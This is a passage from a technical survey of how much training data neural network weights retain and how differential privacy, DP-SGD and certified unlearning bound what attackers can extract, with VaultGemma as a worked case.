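The trained weight is the same in all four cases. Across 7 billion such weights, the wider reference would add about 18 billion bits, which is most of the capacity estimated above. The figure grows without limit as the reference gets wider. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) uses a reference so spread out that its probabilities have no finite sum, so the paper's bound includes an arbitrary constant. Such a measure can still show whether one network holds more information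 than another measured against the same reference, but it can't establish that a network holds fewer than some number of bits.

One choice of reference gives the KL divergence a fixed meaning. If Q is the overall distribution of noisy weights across all possible datasets, the average KL divergence equals the mutual information between the noisy weights and the dataset. Achille and colleagues call this choice generally unrealistic, because computing it requires knowing how likely every possible dataset was. A more practical version estimates the information from how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. In a toy model with one parameter, they found that this estimate exceeded the true mutual information by orders of magnitude.

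A more serious problem for a safety guarantee is that the noise is hypothetical. Achille and colleagues use it to measure information, but leave the trained weights unchanged. A developer who releases those weights gives an attacker all the digits that the calculation treated as noise, and the bound does not cover them. Achille and colleagues also note that details irrelevant to a network's task may remain in its weights even though the network can't access them. Someone who holds the weights isn't restricted to running the network as its developer intended. The KL divergence limits what an attacker can learn only if the developer adds the noise before release.

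### Why accurate models retain training data

If the total is too large, a developer might try to train a model that retains much less. For some tasks, this necessarily lowers accuracy. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) studies a simplified version of next-word prediction. The data come from many sources, each with its own random string of d bits. A training example gives the beginning of one string, cut off at a random point, and the model must later predict the next bit at another random point.

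Many sources appear only once in the training data. If there are as many examples as equally common sources, about 37% of the examples are the only one from their source. The learner can't tell which bit of such an example a future question will require, so it has to keep nearly all of them. In the simplest case, with one source and no errors in the data, a learner whose error rate is within ε of the best possible must retain at least

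((d + 1) / 2) × (1 − h(2ε)) bits

The average training example has (d + 1)/2 bits, so at ε = 1% the model must retain 86% of it. For n examples from many sources, the model must retain a constant fraction of the whole dataset. This holds for every learning algorithm and type of model. Brown and colleagues also trained classifiers on a related task and attacked them using only their outputs. On average, the attacks recovered over 97% of the bits in examples that were alone in their group.

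Feldman and colleagues extend the result to topics with several examples, using a strong data processing inequality. For some pairs of random quantities A and B, there is a number ρ below 1 such that every W that depends on A only through B satisfies

I(W; A) ≤ ρ × I(W; B)

The ordinary inequality is the case ρ = 1. In the earlier example, where a bit passes through 11% noise, ρ = 0.61. Feldman and colleagues use the inequality to find the least information a model must hold about its training data. Let B be the training data, A a new example of the same kind, and W the trained model. To recognise the new example, the model must hold some information about it, so it must hold at least 1/ρ times as much about the training data.

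A calculation from their theorem shows how large the factor can be. Suppose every example is a list of 40,000 yes-or-no features, and two examples of the same kind agree on 51% of them on average, while unrelated examples agree on 50%. That is 20,400 matches instead of 20,000, and chance typically shifts the count by only 100, so one stored example is enough to recognise others fairly reliably. But the correlation between two examples of the same kind is only 0.02, so ρ is 0.02², or 0.0004, and the factor 1/ρ is 2,500. A model with an error rate of 5% needs at least 3.8 bits of information about a new example. It must therefore retain more than 9,300 bits about the single training example, not counting anything it has learned about that kind of example in general. Storing about 27,000 of the features and counting matches would be enough to reach that error rate.

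More data reduces how much a learner must memorize, because it can average out the peculiarities of each example. With n examples of a kind, the required memorization in this problem falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, and it almost disappears once n is well above the square root of the number of features. In another problem, it falls by a factor of four with each additional example. Rare topics benefit least, so a model that is accurate on them must keep the most detail about the few records that cover them.

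These problems are deliberately simple, and the conclusion depends on how memorization is defined. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) notes that in some settings, a suitable randomized compression of the model can avoid memorization that appears unavoidable under another definition. In other settings, the consequences are worse than a lower bound on bits would imply. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) proves that in a class of convex learning problems, the memorization needed for accuracy lets an attacker reconstruct whole training examples.

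The lower bounds rule out an accurate model that holds little information in total, but they don't rule out removing a chosen topic. In Brown and colleagues' setting, with N equally common sources, a developer could discard every example from one source and lose at most 1/N in accuracy. The model would then contain nothing about that source's string, because the strings are independent. Brown and colleagues call this independence a significant simplification for natural language, where a model can learn about a missing document from others on the same subject.

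## Differential privacy, where the argument works

An accurate model has to hold a lot of information in total, but it usually doesn't need any particular training record. Differential privacy builds on this by guaranteeing that training on two datasets that differ in a single record produces nearly the same distribution of weights.

### The definition and post-processing

Let D be a dataset and D₀ the same dataset with one record blanked out. Let W and W₀ be the random weights that training produces from each. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set E of possible weights,

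P(W ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(W₀ ∈ E) + δ

and the same inequality holds with W and W₀ exchanged. Some papers swap in a different record instead of a blank, which can double ε.

The guarantee is pure when δ is zero, meaning that adding or removing the record changes the probability of any set of weights by at most a factor of e^ε. A positive δ allows exceptions, which can be serious. For example, a procedure that published one randomly chosen record out of n, and otherwise ignored its data, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, therefore ask for a δ no larger than 1/n.

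This definition avoids most of the difficulties with mutual information. W₀ supplies a clear reference distribution. The inequality holds whatever the other records are, so it applies even if the attacker knows all of them. It needs no prior, and in the pure case it limits the maximal leakage about a record to 1.44 × ε bits.

Anything an attacker computes from the weights inherits the guarantee. Take an elicitation method g that involves no chance, and any set B of outputs, such as all replies that contain a certain address. Let E be the set of weights from which g produces an output in B. The output falls in B exactly when the weights fall in E, so

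P(g(W) ∈ B) = P(W ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(W₀ ∈ E) + δ = e^ε × P(g(W₀) ∈ B) + δ

If the method also uses random draws, the inequality holds for each draw and therefore on average. This is the post-processing property, which *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states for deterministic functions. It plays the same role here as the data processing inequality does for mutual information.

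Like that inequality, this guarantee holds for every elicitation method, including ones not yet invented and ones with unlimited computation. The only condition is that g has no other access to the record, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who fine-tunes the model on a copy of the record.

### Private gradient descent

Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of records, computes the gradient (the direction in which changing the weights would increase the loss fastest), and moves the weights a little the opposite way. The standard private version is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Each step, as Hayes and colleagues describe it, goes like this:

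1. Put each record into the batch independently with probability q.
2. Compute each record's gradient separately, and shorten any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
3. Add up the gradients, then add bell-curve noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Use the noisy sum to update the weights.

Blanking out a record changes the sum by at most C, because step 2 limits every gradient to that length. To tell whether the record was there, an attacker must therefore distinguish two bell curves with standard deviation σC whose centres are at most C apart. The new weights depend only on the old weights and the noisy sum, so by the post-processing property, the update has the same privacy guarantee as the noisy sum.

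This argument assumes nothing about the shape of the loss, so it does not need the quadratic loss that Golatkar and colleagues relied on for exact removal. One record can still send training into a different valley of the loss, but the noise makes training almost as likely to go there without the record. Some analyses obtain a smaller ε by accounting for how later steps obscure the effects of earlier ones, but the original version of this refinement assumed convexity, as Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) note in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*.

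The privacy cost of a whole run is a sum over its steps. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, derive it for an attacker who sees the weights after every step and knows every other record. If the records are independent, the chain rule gives

I(record; weights after every step | other records) ≤ Σ KL(P_t ‖ Q_t)

Here Q_t is a bell curve with standard deviation σ centred on 0. P_t is a mixture that follows the same curve with probability 1 − q and a copy centred on 1 with probability q. If every step uses every record (q = 1), each step adds 0.72/σ² bits to the bound, so 100 steps with σ = 10 add 0.72 bit. If each record has only a 1% chance of entering a step (q = 0.01), the total falls by a factor of about 10,000, because for small q it is proportional to q². But each batch is also smaller, so the same noise hides more of what the model could learn from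 it.

Bourne and Allison point out that the sum does not depend on the model's architecture or its number of parameters. A developer can calculate it before training starts. The corresponding rule of thumb for ε, which Hayes and colleagues quote, is

ε ≈ q × √(T × ln(1/δ)) / σ

for T steps. It grows with the square root of T because the random errors of different steps partly cancel. In practice, developers use numerical methods that give tighter values.

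### From ε to attack limits

A membership test asks whether a given record was in the training data. Suppose it was there with probability one half. Let a be the chance that the attacker answers "yes" when the record was there, and b the chance of a "yes" when it was not. Pure ε-privacy requires a ≤ e^ε × b for the answer "yes" and 1 − b ≤ e^ε × (1 − a) for the answer "no". Adding the two gives

a + (1 − b) ≤ e^ε × (2 − (a + (1 − b)))

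The attacker's accuracy is half of a + (1 − b), so

accuracy ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (Guo, Karrer and colleagues, 2022) uses an equivalent formula to show how quickly this protection weakens as ε increases. At ε = 0.1, an attacker is right at most about 53% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. At ε = 2, the limit is 88%. The paper also cites evidence that private training methods needed an ε of at least 2 to reach reasonable accuracy even on MNIST, an easy dataset of handwritten digits.

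An attacker who wants the content of a record, and not just its presence, has a harder task. Let Y be the unknown record, drawn from any prior, and let g(W) be the attacker's guess. For each possible record y, the definition compares the real run with one in which the record was blank:

P(g(W) = y, given Y = y) ≤ e^ε × P(g(W₀) = y)

Multiply both sides by the prior probability of y and add up over all y. The left-hand side becomes the chance that the attacker is right. The right-hand side becomes e^ε times the chance that someone is right who sees only W₀. Those weights have no connection with Y, so that person can do no better than the best blind guess. Therefore

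P(correct guess) ≤ e^ε × P(best blind guess)

With ε = 2 the factor is 7.4, so a one-in-a-million chance becomes at most 7.4 in a million. The same ε allows up to 88% accuracy on a membership test. A positive δ is added to the right-hand side, so for secrets that are extremely hard to guess, δ is the largest term in the bound.

| ε | Highest accuracy on a membership test | Factor on the chance of guessing a record | One in a million becomes at most |
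|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1 | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million |
| 2 | 88.1% | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million |
| 8 | 99.97% | 2,981 | 0.3% |
| 20 | over 99.9999% | 485 million | no limit |

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, prove a more general form of the guessing bound, in which any guess, including the blind one, succeeds if it lands within a chosen distance of the true record. They also prove a partial converse. If a training procedure sufficiently limits exact guessing for every pair of candidate records, under suitably lopsided priors, then it must be differentially private. An attacker who has narrowed the record down to two candidates is in effect running a membership test, so protecting against every prior leads back to the original definition of differential privacy.

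### How close attacks come to the bounds

Balle and colleagues also attacked trained models. Their attacker knows every training record except one and trains many models, each with a different candidate for the missing record. The attacker then trains another network to reconstruct the missing image from a model's weights. This network recovered recognisable images from small image classifiers trained without differential privacy, but it failed when the attacker did not know the model's random initial weights. The guarantee of differential privacy holds even against an attacker who knows those weights, provided the noise added during training stays secret.

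Training with DP-SGD stopped the attack even at a large ε, with little loss of accuracy. Either the attack was weak, or a large ε protects against reconstruction better than the membership bound suggests. Balle and colleagues give a reason to believe the second explanation. If the attacker knows almost nothing about a record with d independent features, the probability that a blind guess succeeds shrinks exponentially in d, so the attacker can have almost no chance of reconstructing the record even when ε is large.

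Other researchers have bounded the size of the error instead of the chance of a match. Guo and colleagues show that an attacker who estimates a number between 0 and 100, such as an age, has a typical error of at least about 20 at ε = 2. This version of their bound covers only unbiased attackers, whose errors average out to zero for every possible true value. An attacker who shifts estimates towards common ages can do better. Hayes and colleagues found a very large gap between this kind of bound and the errors of real attacks on images.

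*Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi, 2022) uses mutual information and Fano's inequality, which suit secrets with a fixed number M of possible values. It concludes that the acceptable ε rises with M. If training leaks at most 2 nats (2.9 bits) about a ten-digit number, Fano's inequality limits an attacker's chance of guessing the number to about 10%. Pure differential privacy with ε = 2 would limit that chance to 7.4 in ten billion. Mutual information gives the weaker limit because it is an average.

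The tightest bound comes from Hayes and colleagues, who skip ε and work directly with the noise. They ask how well any test could distinguish the noisy sums with the record from those without it. If every step uses every record, the answer has a closed form. Write Φ for the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given point, and κ for the chance of a correct blind guess. Then

P(correct guess) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √T / σ)

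With ten equally likely candidates, 100 steps and σ = 11, the chance rises from 10% to at most 35%. The same noise satisfies differential privacy with ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, but the general factor of e⁴ ≈ 55 would give no limit, since 55 times 10% is more than 100%.

Their attack nearly reaches this bound. For each candidate image, the attacker computes the gradient it would have produced and measures how well that gradient lines up with the noisy sums. The best match is the guess. Hayes and colleagues fixed ε at 4 and δ at 10⁻⁵ and varied how often each record entered a batch:

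| Chance of entering each batch | Upper bound on correct guesses | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 35% | about 32% |
| 1% | about 20% | about 15% |

So ε alone does not determine how well training protects a record's content. The attack comes close to the bound here, but the attacker has a short list of candidates and sees every noisy sum. Someone who has only the released weights knows much less. In a comparison without a shortlist, attacks on the intermediate sums beat attacks on the final weights by orders of magnitude at large ε. For a released model, the bounds still hold, but they probably overstate what an attacker can extract.

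Bourne and Allison derive a lower bound on the error in an attacker's best reconstruction of a training image, relative to a guess that ignores the model. On a dataset of celebrity faces, with ε = 16, the typical pixel error must stay above 51% of that guess's error. The private model still classified 96.1% of test images correctly, one percentage point below the model without privacy. Real attacks had larger errors than the bound requires. Much of the gap came from a simplification in the proof, which splits the image into blocks and treats all the leaked information as if it were about each block. This bound too is an average over images, so an attacker may reconstruct some of them more accurately.

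### Facts that appear in many records

All of these limits concern one record, but the same fact may appear in ten. Blanking out those ten records one at a time changes the probability of any set of weights by a factor of at most e^ε at each step, and so by at most e^(10ε) in total. This rule is called group privacy. If ε is 2 for one record, it is 20 for ten, and the attacker's chance of guessing the fact could rise by a factor of up to about 485 million. For a one-in-a-million guess, the bound is then far above 100%, so it rules nothing out.

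The allowance for exceptions grows too. For k records it becomes

δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

With ε = 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion, this exceeds 1 at thirteen records, and from there on the rule gives no protection even to a secret that nobody could guess. A developer could restore ε = 2 for groups of ten by training with ε = 0.2 for each record and a much smaller δ, but that requires far more noise or far more data.

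Differential privacy is designed to let a model learn what many records have in common while hiding what is peculiar to each. It therefore does not keep out knowledge that thousands of documents share, such as how to write malware or culture a pathogen. A model could fully satisfy the definition and still explain everything that is common knowledge among microbiologists. The protection applies to a dangerous document only if a single record holds all of it and its content appears nowhere else in the training data.

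A developer could instead treat all documents on a dangerous topic as a single record and clip their combined gradient to length C. The guarantee would then cover the whole topic. But this requires a complete list of the relevant documents, and a developer who had such a list could leave those documents out of training.

Privacy noise can keep a model from learning a fact even when the formal guarantee is too weak to be useful. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained the small language model GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, repeating them up to 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. Without privacy noise, a pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it needed 60 repetitions per pass. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none of the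 facts, even those it had seen 900 times, although the group privacy rule gives no useful limit anywhere near that many repetitions. The experiment was small, with five facts at each frequency, and larger batches would make shared facts easier to learn.

### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, in September 2025. In the announcement *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) describe it as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. The technical report *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) states that the training data contained 13 trillion tokens and that the guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

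The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Short documents share a sequence, and long ones take up several. A ten-page document has roughly 7,500 tokens and fills about eight sequences, which raises ε to 16 for the whole document. Repetition also weakens the guarantee, because the training mixture can include the same document up to seven times and each copy counts as a separate unit. For a short document with seven copies, ε rises to 14 and the factor to 1.2 million.

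Sinha and McKenna explain that, as a result, VaultGemma "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that many sequences contain.

The published δ is slightly larger than one over the number of training sequences, since thirteen trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences. The guarantee would therefore permit a procedure that published one random sequence in full. DP-SGD does not fail in that way, because its noise makes severe leaks much rarer than mild ones, but this follows from the algorithm's design and not from the published ε and δ.

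The published settings allow a more informative calculation. Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each, so a typical sequence was used in four steps. With the reported noise (σ = 0.614), the sum from Bourne and Allison comes to about 0.0016 bit per sequence, even for an attacker who sees the weights after every step. Pure differential privacy with ε = 2 would allow up to 2.9 bits per sequence.

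The same calculation shows how protection declines with repetition. If ten sequences contain the same secret, each step is about ten times as likely to include one of them, and the leak grows almost a hundredfold, to about 0.15 bit. By Fano's inequality, an attacker could then guess a secret with a million equally likely values at most 1.2% of the time, whereas the group privacy rule gave no limit. With a hundred sequences, the leak could reach about 13 bits, which allows a success rate of around 70%. Direct accounting therefore gives useful limits for up to a few dozen copies instead of a few, but this is still far fewer than the thousands of documents that teach a dangerous skill. Direct accounting also assumes that the secret is unrelated to the rest of the training data.

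To test for memorization, Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They counted both exact copies and near copies that differed by up to 10%. They detected none from VaultGemma, but some from every earlier Gemma model. A test of one attack would prove little on its own, but this result agrees with the differential privacy bound, which also covers all other attacks.

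The price was a large loss of capability. The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without privacy, and with a version of GPT-2 from 2019:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

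Sinha and McKenna estimate that privately trained models are about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. The noise added in training explains much of this gap. Across a billion coordinates, σ = 0.614 gives a noise vector about 19,000 times as long as the longest gradient any one sequence can contribute. Only patterns shared by many sequences in a batch stand out from the noise, which is why VaultGemma needed such large batches.

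Differentially private training particularly reduces factual accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues had models write encyclopedia articles and used another language model to check each claim against the original. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although those articles did not exist when it was trained. VaultGemma wrote false claims in place of what it had failed to learn, rather than just leaving it out. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. In the next-bit problem of Brown and colleagues, an accurate model has to retain most of the bits in a record that is the only one from its source, but pure differential privacy with ε = 2 allows it to retain fewer than three bits.

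VaultGemma was still the standard example a year later. Sinha's June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, presented it as proof that differential privacy works at production scale, and Ramesh and colleagues used it for their September 2026 tests of private pretraining. Sinha's talk then turned to private fine-tuning of existing models, which takes much less compute because the model has already learned the language and needs to learn less from the noisy steps. But the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. As Sinha and colleagues warn, anything the model memorized during ordinary pretraining stays in the weights, and an attacker can still extract it.

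## Unlearning certificates and the trouble with non-convex training

VaultGemma's guarantee was demanding because private training protects every record, including those nobody will ever ask to remove. Machine unlearning starts from an ordinary model instead. After training, a developer picks a forget set D_f and changes the weights to resemble those of a model trained only on the retained data D_r. If the two models are close enough, no elicitation method can distinguish them. For neural networks, the hard part is proving how close the models are.

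### The retrained model as the reference

A model's failure on the forget set can itself reveal which data was removed. Golatkar and colleagues trained a small network to recognise ten celebrities and then tried to remove 100 photographs of one of them. A network retrained without those photographs got only 15.3% of them wrong, because it had trained on other pictures of the same person. If a network got all 100 wrong, an observer could use those errors to identify the removed photographs. Further training on random labels for the forget set had a similar effect, because the network's confidence on those images then differed from a retrained network's.

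Golatkar and colleagues therefore compare the unlearned weights, W_u, with the weights W_r from a reference procedure that never uses the forget set. For any attribute Y of the forget set and any readout function f,

I(Y; f(W_u)) ≤ average of KL(P(W_u | D_f, D_r) ‖ P(W_r | D_r))

where the average is over possible forget sets. This follows from the two properties of KL divergence introduced with the data processing inequality. The retained data stay fixed throughout, so the bound applies even to an attacker who has all of them.

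The reference must not depend on the forget set. Otherwise, as Golatkar and colleagues point out, a developer could leave the model unchanged, name a second model trained on all the data as the reference, and get a divergence of zero.

Later work mostly uses a definition modelled on differential privacy. An unlearning procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every dataset, every forget set and every set E of possible weights,

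P(W_u ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(W_r ∈ E) + δ

and the same inequality holds with W_u and W_r exchanged. Koloskova and colleagues call the reference procedure the certifying algorithm and require only that one exists. In Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, it is ordinary retraining. Koloskova and colleagues mostly use retraining followed by the unlearning procedure itself, with nothing to forget. That makes a certificate easier to obtain, since any damage the procedure does to a model appears on both sides of the comparison. A procedure that replaced every weight with zero would satisfy the definition perfectly, so a certificate does not guarantee that the model still works.

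Differentially private training satisfies the definition without any unlearning step, but it is not the only way to satisfy it. Guo and colleagues give the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training records and compares each new input with them. This classifier is not differentially private, but deleting a stored record removes it completely.

The guarantee survives post-processing and holds for each particular forget set, so it applies even if the attacker has a copy of that set. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on the copy gives nearly the same results as fine-tuning the reference model on it, so the earlier training gives the attacker almost no advantage. Many methods without certificates don't meet this standard. In *SoK*, a survey of 187 works on keeping knowledge out of models, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to recover a forgotten class of images by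 changing the weights slightly. After two common unlearning methods, the results were far from those for a retrained network, which suggests that knowledge of the class had survived.

### Removing a record from a convex model

Guo and colleagues show how to obtain a certificate with little computation when the loss is convex and has a single lowest point. Training finds that point, w*. Removing a record moves it, so the method has to estimate its new position.

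At w* the gradient of the full loss is zero, so the gradient of the retained loss is exactly minus the gradient g of the removed record. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the retained loss, which describes its curvature in every direction. A Newton step uses both to estimate the new lowest point:

w_new = w* + H⁻¹g

Suppose a one-parameter model estimates the average of the numbers 1, 2 and 6 by minimizing the sum of squared errors. Training gives 3. To remove the 6, the developer calculates the gradient of its squared error, 2 × (3 − 6) = −6, and the curvature from the other two numbers, which is 4. The step divides the gradient by the curvature and adds the result to 3, which gives 3 − 6/4 = 1.5, the average of 1 and 2.

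The answer is exact because the loss is quadratic. In logistic regression, a standard convex method for classification, the curvature changes along the way and the step misses slightly. Guo and colleagues measure the miss by the gradient that remains at the new point, which would be zero at the true minimum. For n records with inputs of length at most 1, and a penalty of strength λ on large weights, they prove that its length is at most

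1 / (λ²(n − 1))

With a million records and λ = 0.01, the remaining gradient is at most 0.01, and the new weights are within about a millionth of the retrained ones.

Unlearning that removes almost all of a record's influence can still reveal that the record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which each weight is non-zero only if one particular record was in that data. If unlearning reduced such a weight only to a billionth, the remainder would still prove that the record had been there.

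To hide the Newton step's remaining error, the developer draws a random vector b before training and adds the term b·w to the loss. If the Newton step leaves a gradient u, the resulting weights are exactly those that perfect retraining would have produced with b − u in place of b. An attacker must distinguish b from b − u, which is nearly impossible if b comes from a wide bell curve and u is short. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 4.9 times the largest possible length of u, or 0.049 in the example above, which is small compared with the combined gradients of a million records.

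The errors from each removal add up, so after 100 removals the leftover gradient could be 100 times as long as after one. Because the developer draws the noise before training, the noise can cover only a limited number of removals before the model needs retraining.

### From distance to noise

The same approach can be stated without convexity. Fix the random choices of training, and suppose that the unlearned weights are then at most a distance Δ from the retrained ones. Add independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every weight of both models. In the bound above, the KL divergence is then at most

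Δ² / (2σ²) nats

For a distance of 10 and a target of 0.5 nat (0.72 bit), σ must be 10. In a network with ten million weights, the noise vector has a length of about 10 × √10,000,000 ≈ 32,000. This noise hides a difference of length 10, but it also overwhelms the trained weights, most of which are far smaller than 1.

The cost is so high because the noise goes in all ten million directions, although the two models differ along only one. If a developer knew that direction, noise of typical length 10 along it would be enough. But finding it requires the retrained model. Golatkar and colleagues instead concentrate the noise in directions that barely affect the loss on the retained data. They tested this on small image networks, using the celebrity photographs and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes:

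| Data to forget | Test error after retraining | Test error after unlearning | Bound on remaining information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 photographs of one celebrity | 10.3% | 13.7% | 3,000 nats |
| All photographs of one celebrity | 18.4% | 20.9% | 12,000 nats |
| 100 CIFAR-10 images from one class | 14.6% | 20.9% | 21,600 nats |
| One whole CIFAR-10 class | 21.1% | 22.8% | 371,500 nats |

Even the lowest bound, 3,000 nats, allows about 43 bits per forgotten photograph, enough to answer 43 yes-or-no questions about each one. The true leak may be much smaller, but the bound can't establish that. Calculating the bound also requires the distance to the retrained weights, and a developer who has those weights could release them instead.

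### What non-convexity breaks

Given a valid distance Δ, the data processing inequality and the noise formula work for any network, because neither assumes convexity. Guo and colleagues' method used convexity to obtain that distance.

A non-convex loss has many minima, so unlearning may reach one that is excellent for the retained data but far from where retraining would have ended. The Newton step is also unreliable, because it leads uphill where the loss curves downwards. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (Guo and Cao, 2026) describes a common fix, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. This stabilises the step but doesn't show where retraining would have ended.

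Another way to bound the distance is to follow two training runs that start from the same weights and differ only in the batches that contained forgotten records. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) reviews results of this kind. Each differing batch pushes the runs apart by a limited amount. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, every later step shrinks the distance between them by some factor, say 0.99. Without convexity, a step can increase the distance by a factor such as 1.01. Over 10,000 steps, an early difference shrinks to almost nothing in the convex case, but can grow by a factor of about 10⁴³ in the other. Real runs stay much closer together than that, but we can't assume this when calculating a certificate.

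These factors depend on the maximum curvature of the loss, which developers rarely know for a neural network. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so the loss has kinks and its curvature has no finite maximum. Koloskova and colleagues report that all earlier certificates for non-convex losses assume a smooth loss, and that most require its maximum curvature as an input. One of these certificates needs noise that grows exponentially with the maximum curvature.

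Research on last-iterate privacy, which studies an attacker who sees only the final weights, avoids comparing two runs step by step. If training adds noise at every step, the distribution of the weights can converge to a limit that does not depend on the starting weights. Continuing the noisy training on the retained data then gradually removes the forget set's influence. Koloskova and colleagues describe two proofs of this kind that do not assume convexity. Both need a smooth loss with a known maximum curvature. One also requires the loss to be bounded, and the other requires a technical condition on the limiting distribution. Koloskova and colleagues conclude that these requirements mostly limit the proofs in practice to smooth convex tasks such as logistic regression.

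Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025) prove a weaker result in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*. Training such networks tends towards weights that satisfy certain optimality conditions. They prove that, when the training examples are nearly at right angles to one another, one step of the right size in the direction that increases the loss on the forgotten example produces weights that nearly satisfy those conditions for the retained data. They describe this as a necessary condition for unlearning. It is not sufficient, because many different weights can satisfy the conditions, and the forgotten example could still affect which of them the procedure reaches.

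### Noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova and colleagues drop the assumptions about the loss and limit the distance by force:

1. If the weight vector is longer than C₀, shorten it to that length.
2. Compute a gradient on the retained data, and shorten it to length C₁ if it is longer.
3. Move the weights against the gradient by γ times its length, and add bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every weight.
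4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been T noisy updates, then fine-tune normally on the retained data.

The last stage needs no noise because it is post-processing that never uses the forget set.

To see why this works, imagine applying the same procedure to the retrained model. After the first step, the two models are at most 2C₀ apart. Each update can separate them by at most another 2γC₁, however the loss curves, because neither gradient is longer than C₁. The noise therefore has to hide a total gap of at most 2C₀ + 2γC₁T. By the formula above, hiding a gap of length a costs a²/(2σ²) nats. Dividing the total into T equal parts, one for each noisy update, gives

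KL ≤ T × (gap / T)² / (2σ²) = 2(C₀ + γC₁T)² / (σ²T)

Hiding the gap between two models a little at a time leads to less total privacy loss than hiding it all at once, because the privacy loss from each part depends on the square of its size. Privacy researchers call this amplification by iteration. In the original version, a smooth convex training loss kept gradient steps from pushing the two models apart. Koloskova and colleagues allow the models to move apart and use the limit on gradient length to bound how far.

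Converted to (ε, δ)-unlearning, their result requires

σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) × (C₀ + γC₁T)² / (ε²T)

The noise per step is lowest at T = C₀/(γC₁), where σ² = 36γC₀C₁ ln(1/δ)/ε².

With C₀ = 5, the two models again start at most 10 apart. If C₁ = 1, γ = 0.001, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best choice is 5,000 steps with σ = 1.44, far less noise per step than the σ = 48 required to add it all at once. But in a network with ten million weights, each step adds a noise vector about 4,600 long, while the gradient moves the weights by at most 0.001. After 5,000 steps, the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 102 per weight, about twice as much as adding it all at once. The gradient updates can move the weights at most 5 in total, so they can't undo the damage from the noise.

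Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step, stops the noise from building up. It also shrinks what remains of the original model.

In experiments, Koloskova and colleagues removed a random tenth of the training data from networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights. On CIFAR-10, the noisy steps reduced accuracy to almost zero, and ordinary fine-tuning then restored it. The network reached 50% accuracy after 23 passes through the data, compared with 30 for retraining from scratch. They also tested a larger network whose main part was trained only on public images, so only a small final section needed unlearning. On the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, unlearning took 32 passes to reach 60% accuracy, compared with 34 for retraining.

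The noise in these experiments appears too small for the stated guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. One CIFAR-10 run used C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10, γ = 0.01, weight decay that halved the weights at each step, 11 noisy steps and σ = 0.257. With these settings, the proof gives a KL bound of 1 nat. By the standard conversion, that corresponds to an ε of nearly 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and reaching ε = 1 would take about seven times as much noise.

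### The faster-retraining argument

Dolgova and Stich applied noisy fine-tuning to a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover during 300 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning. One cause is the number of weights that receive noise. They prove a minimum noise level that holds for any choice of T, but it applies only to this method of proof, and another analysis might allow less noise.

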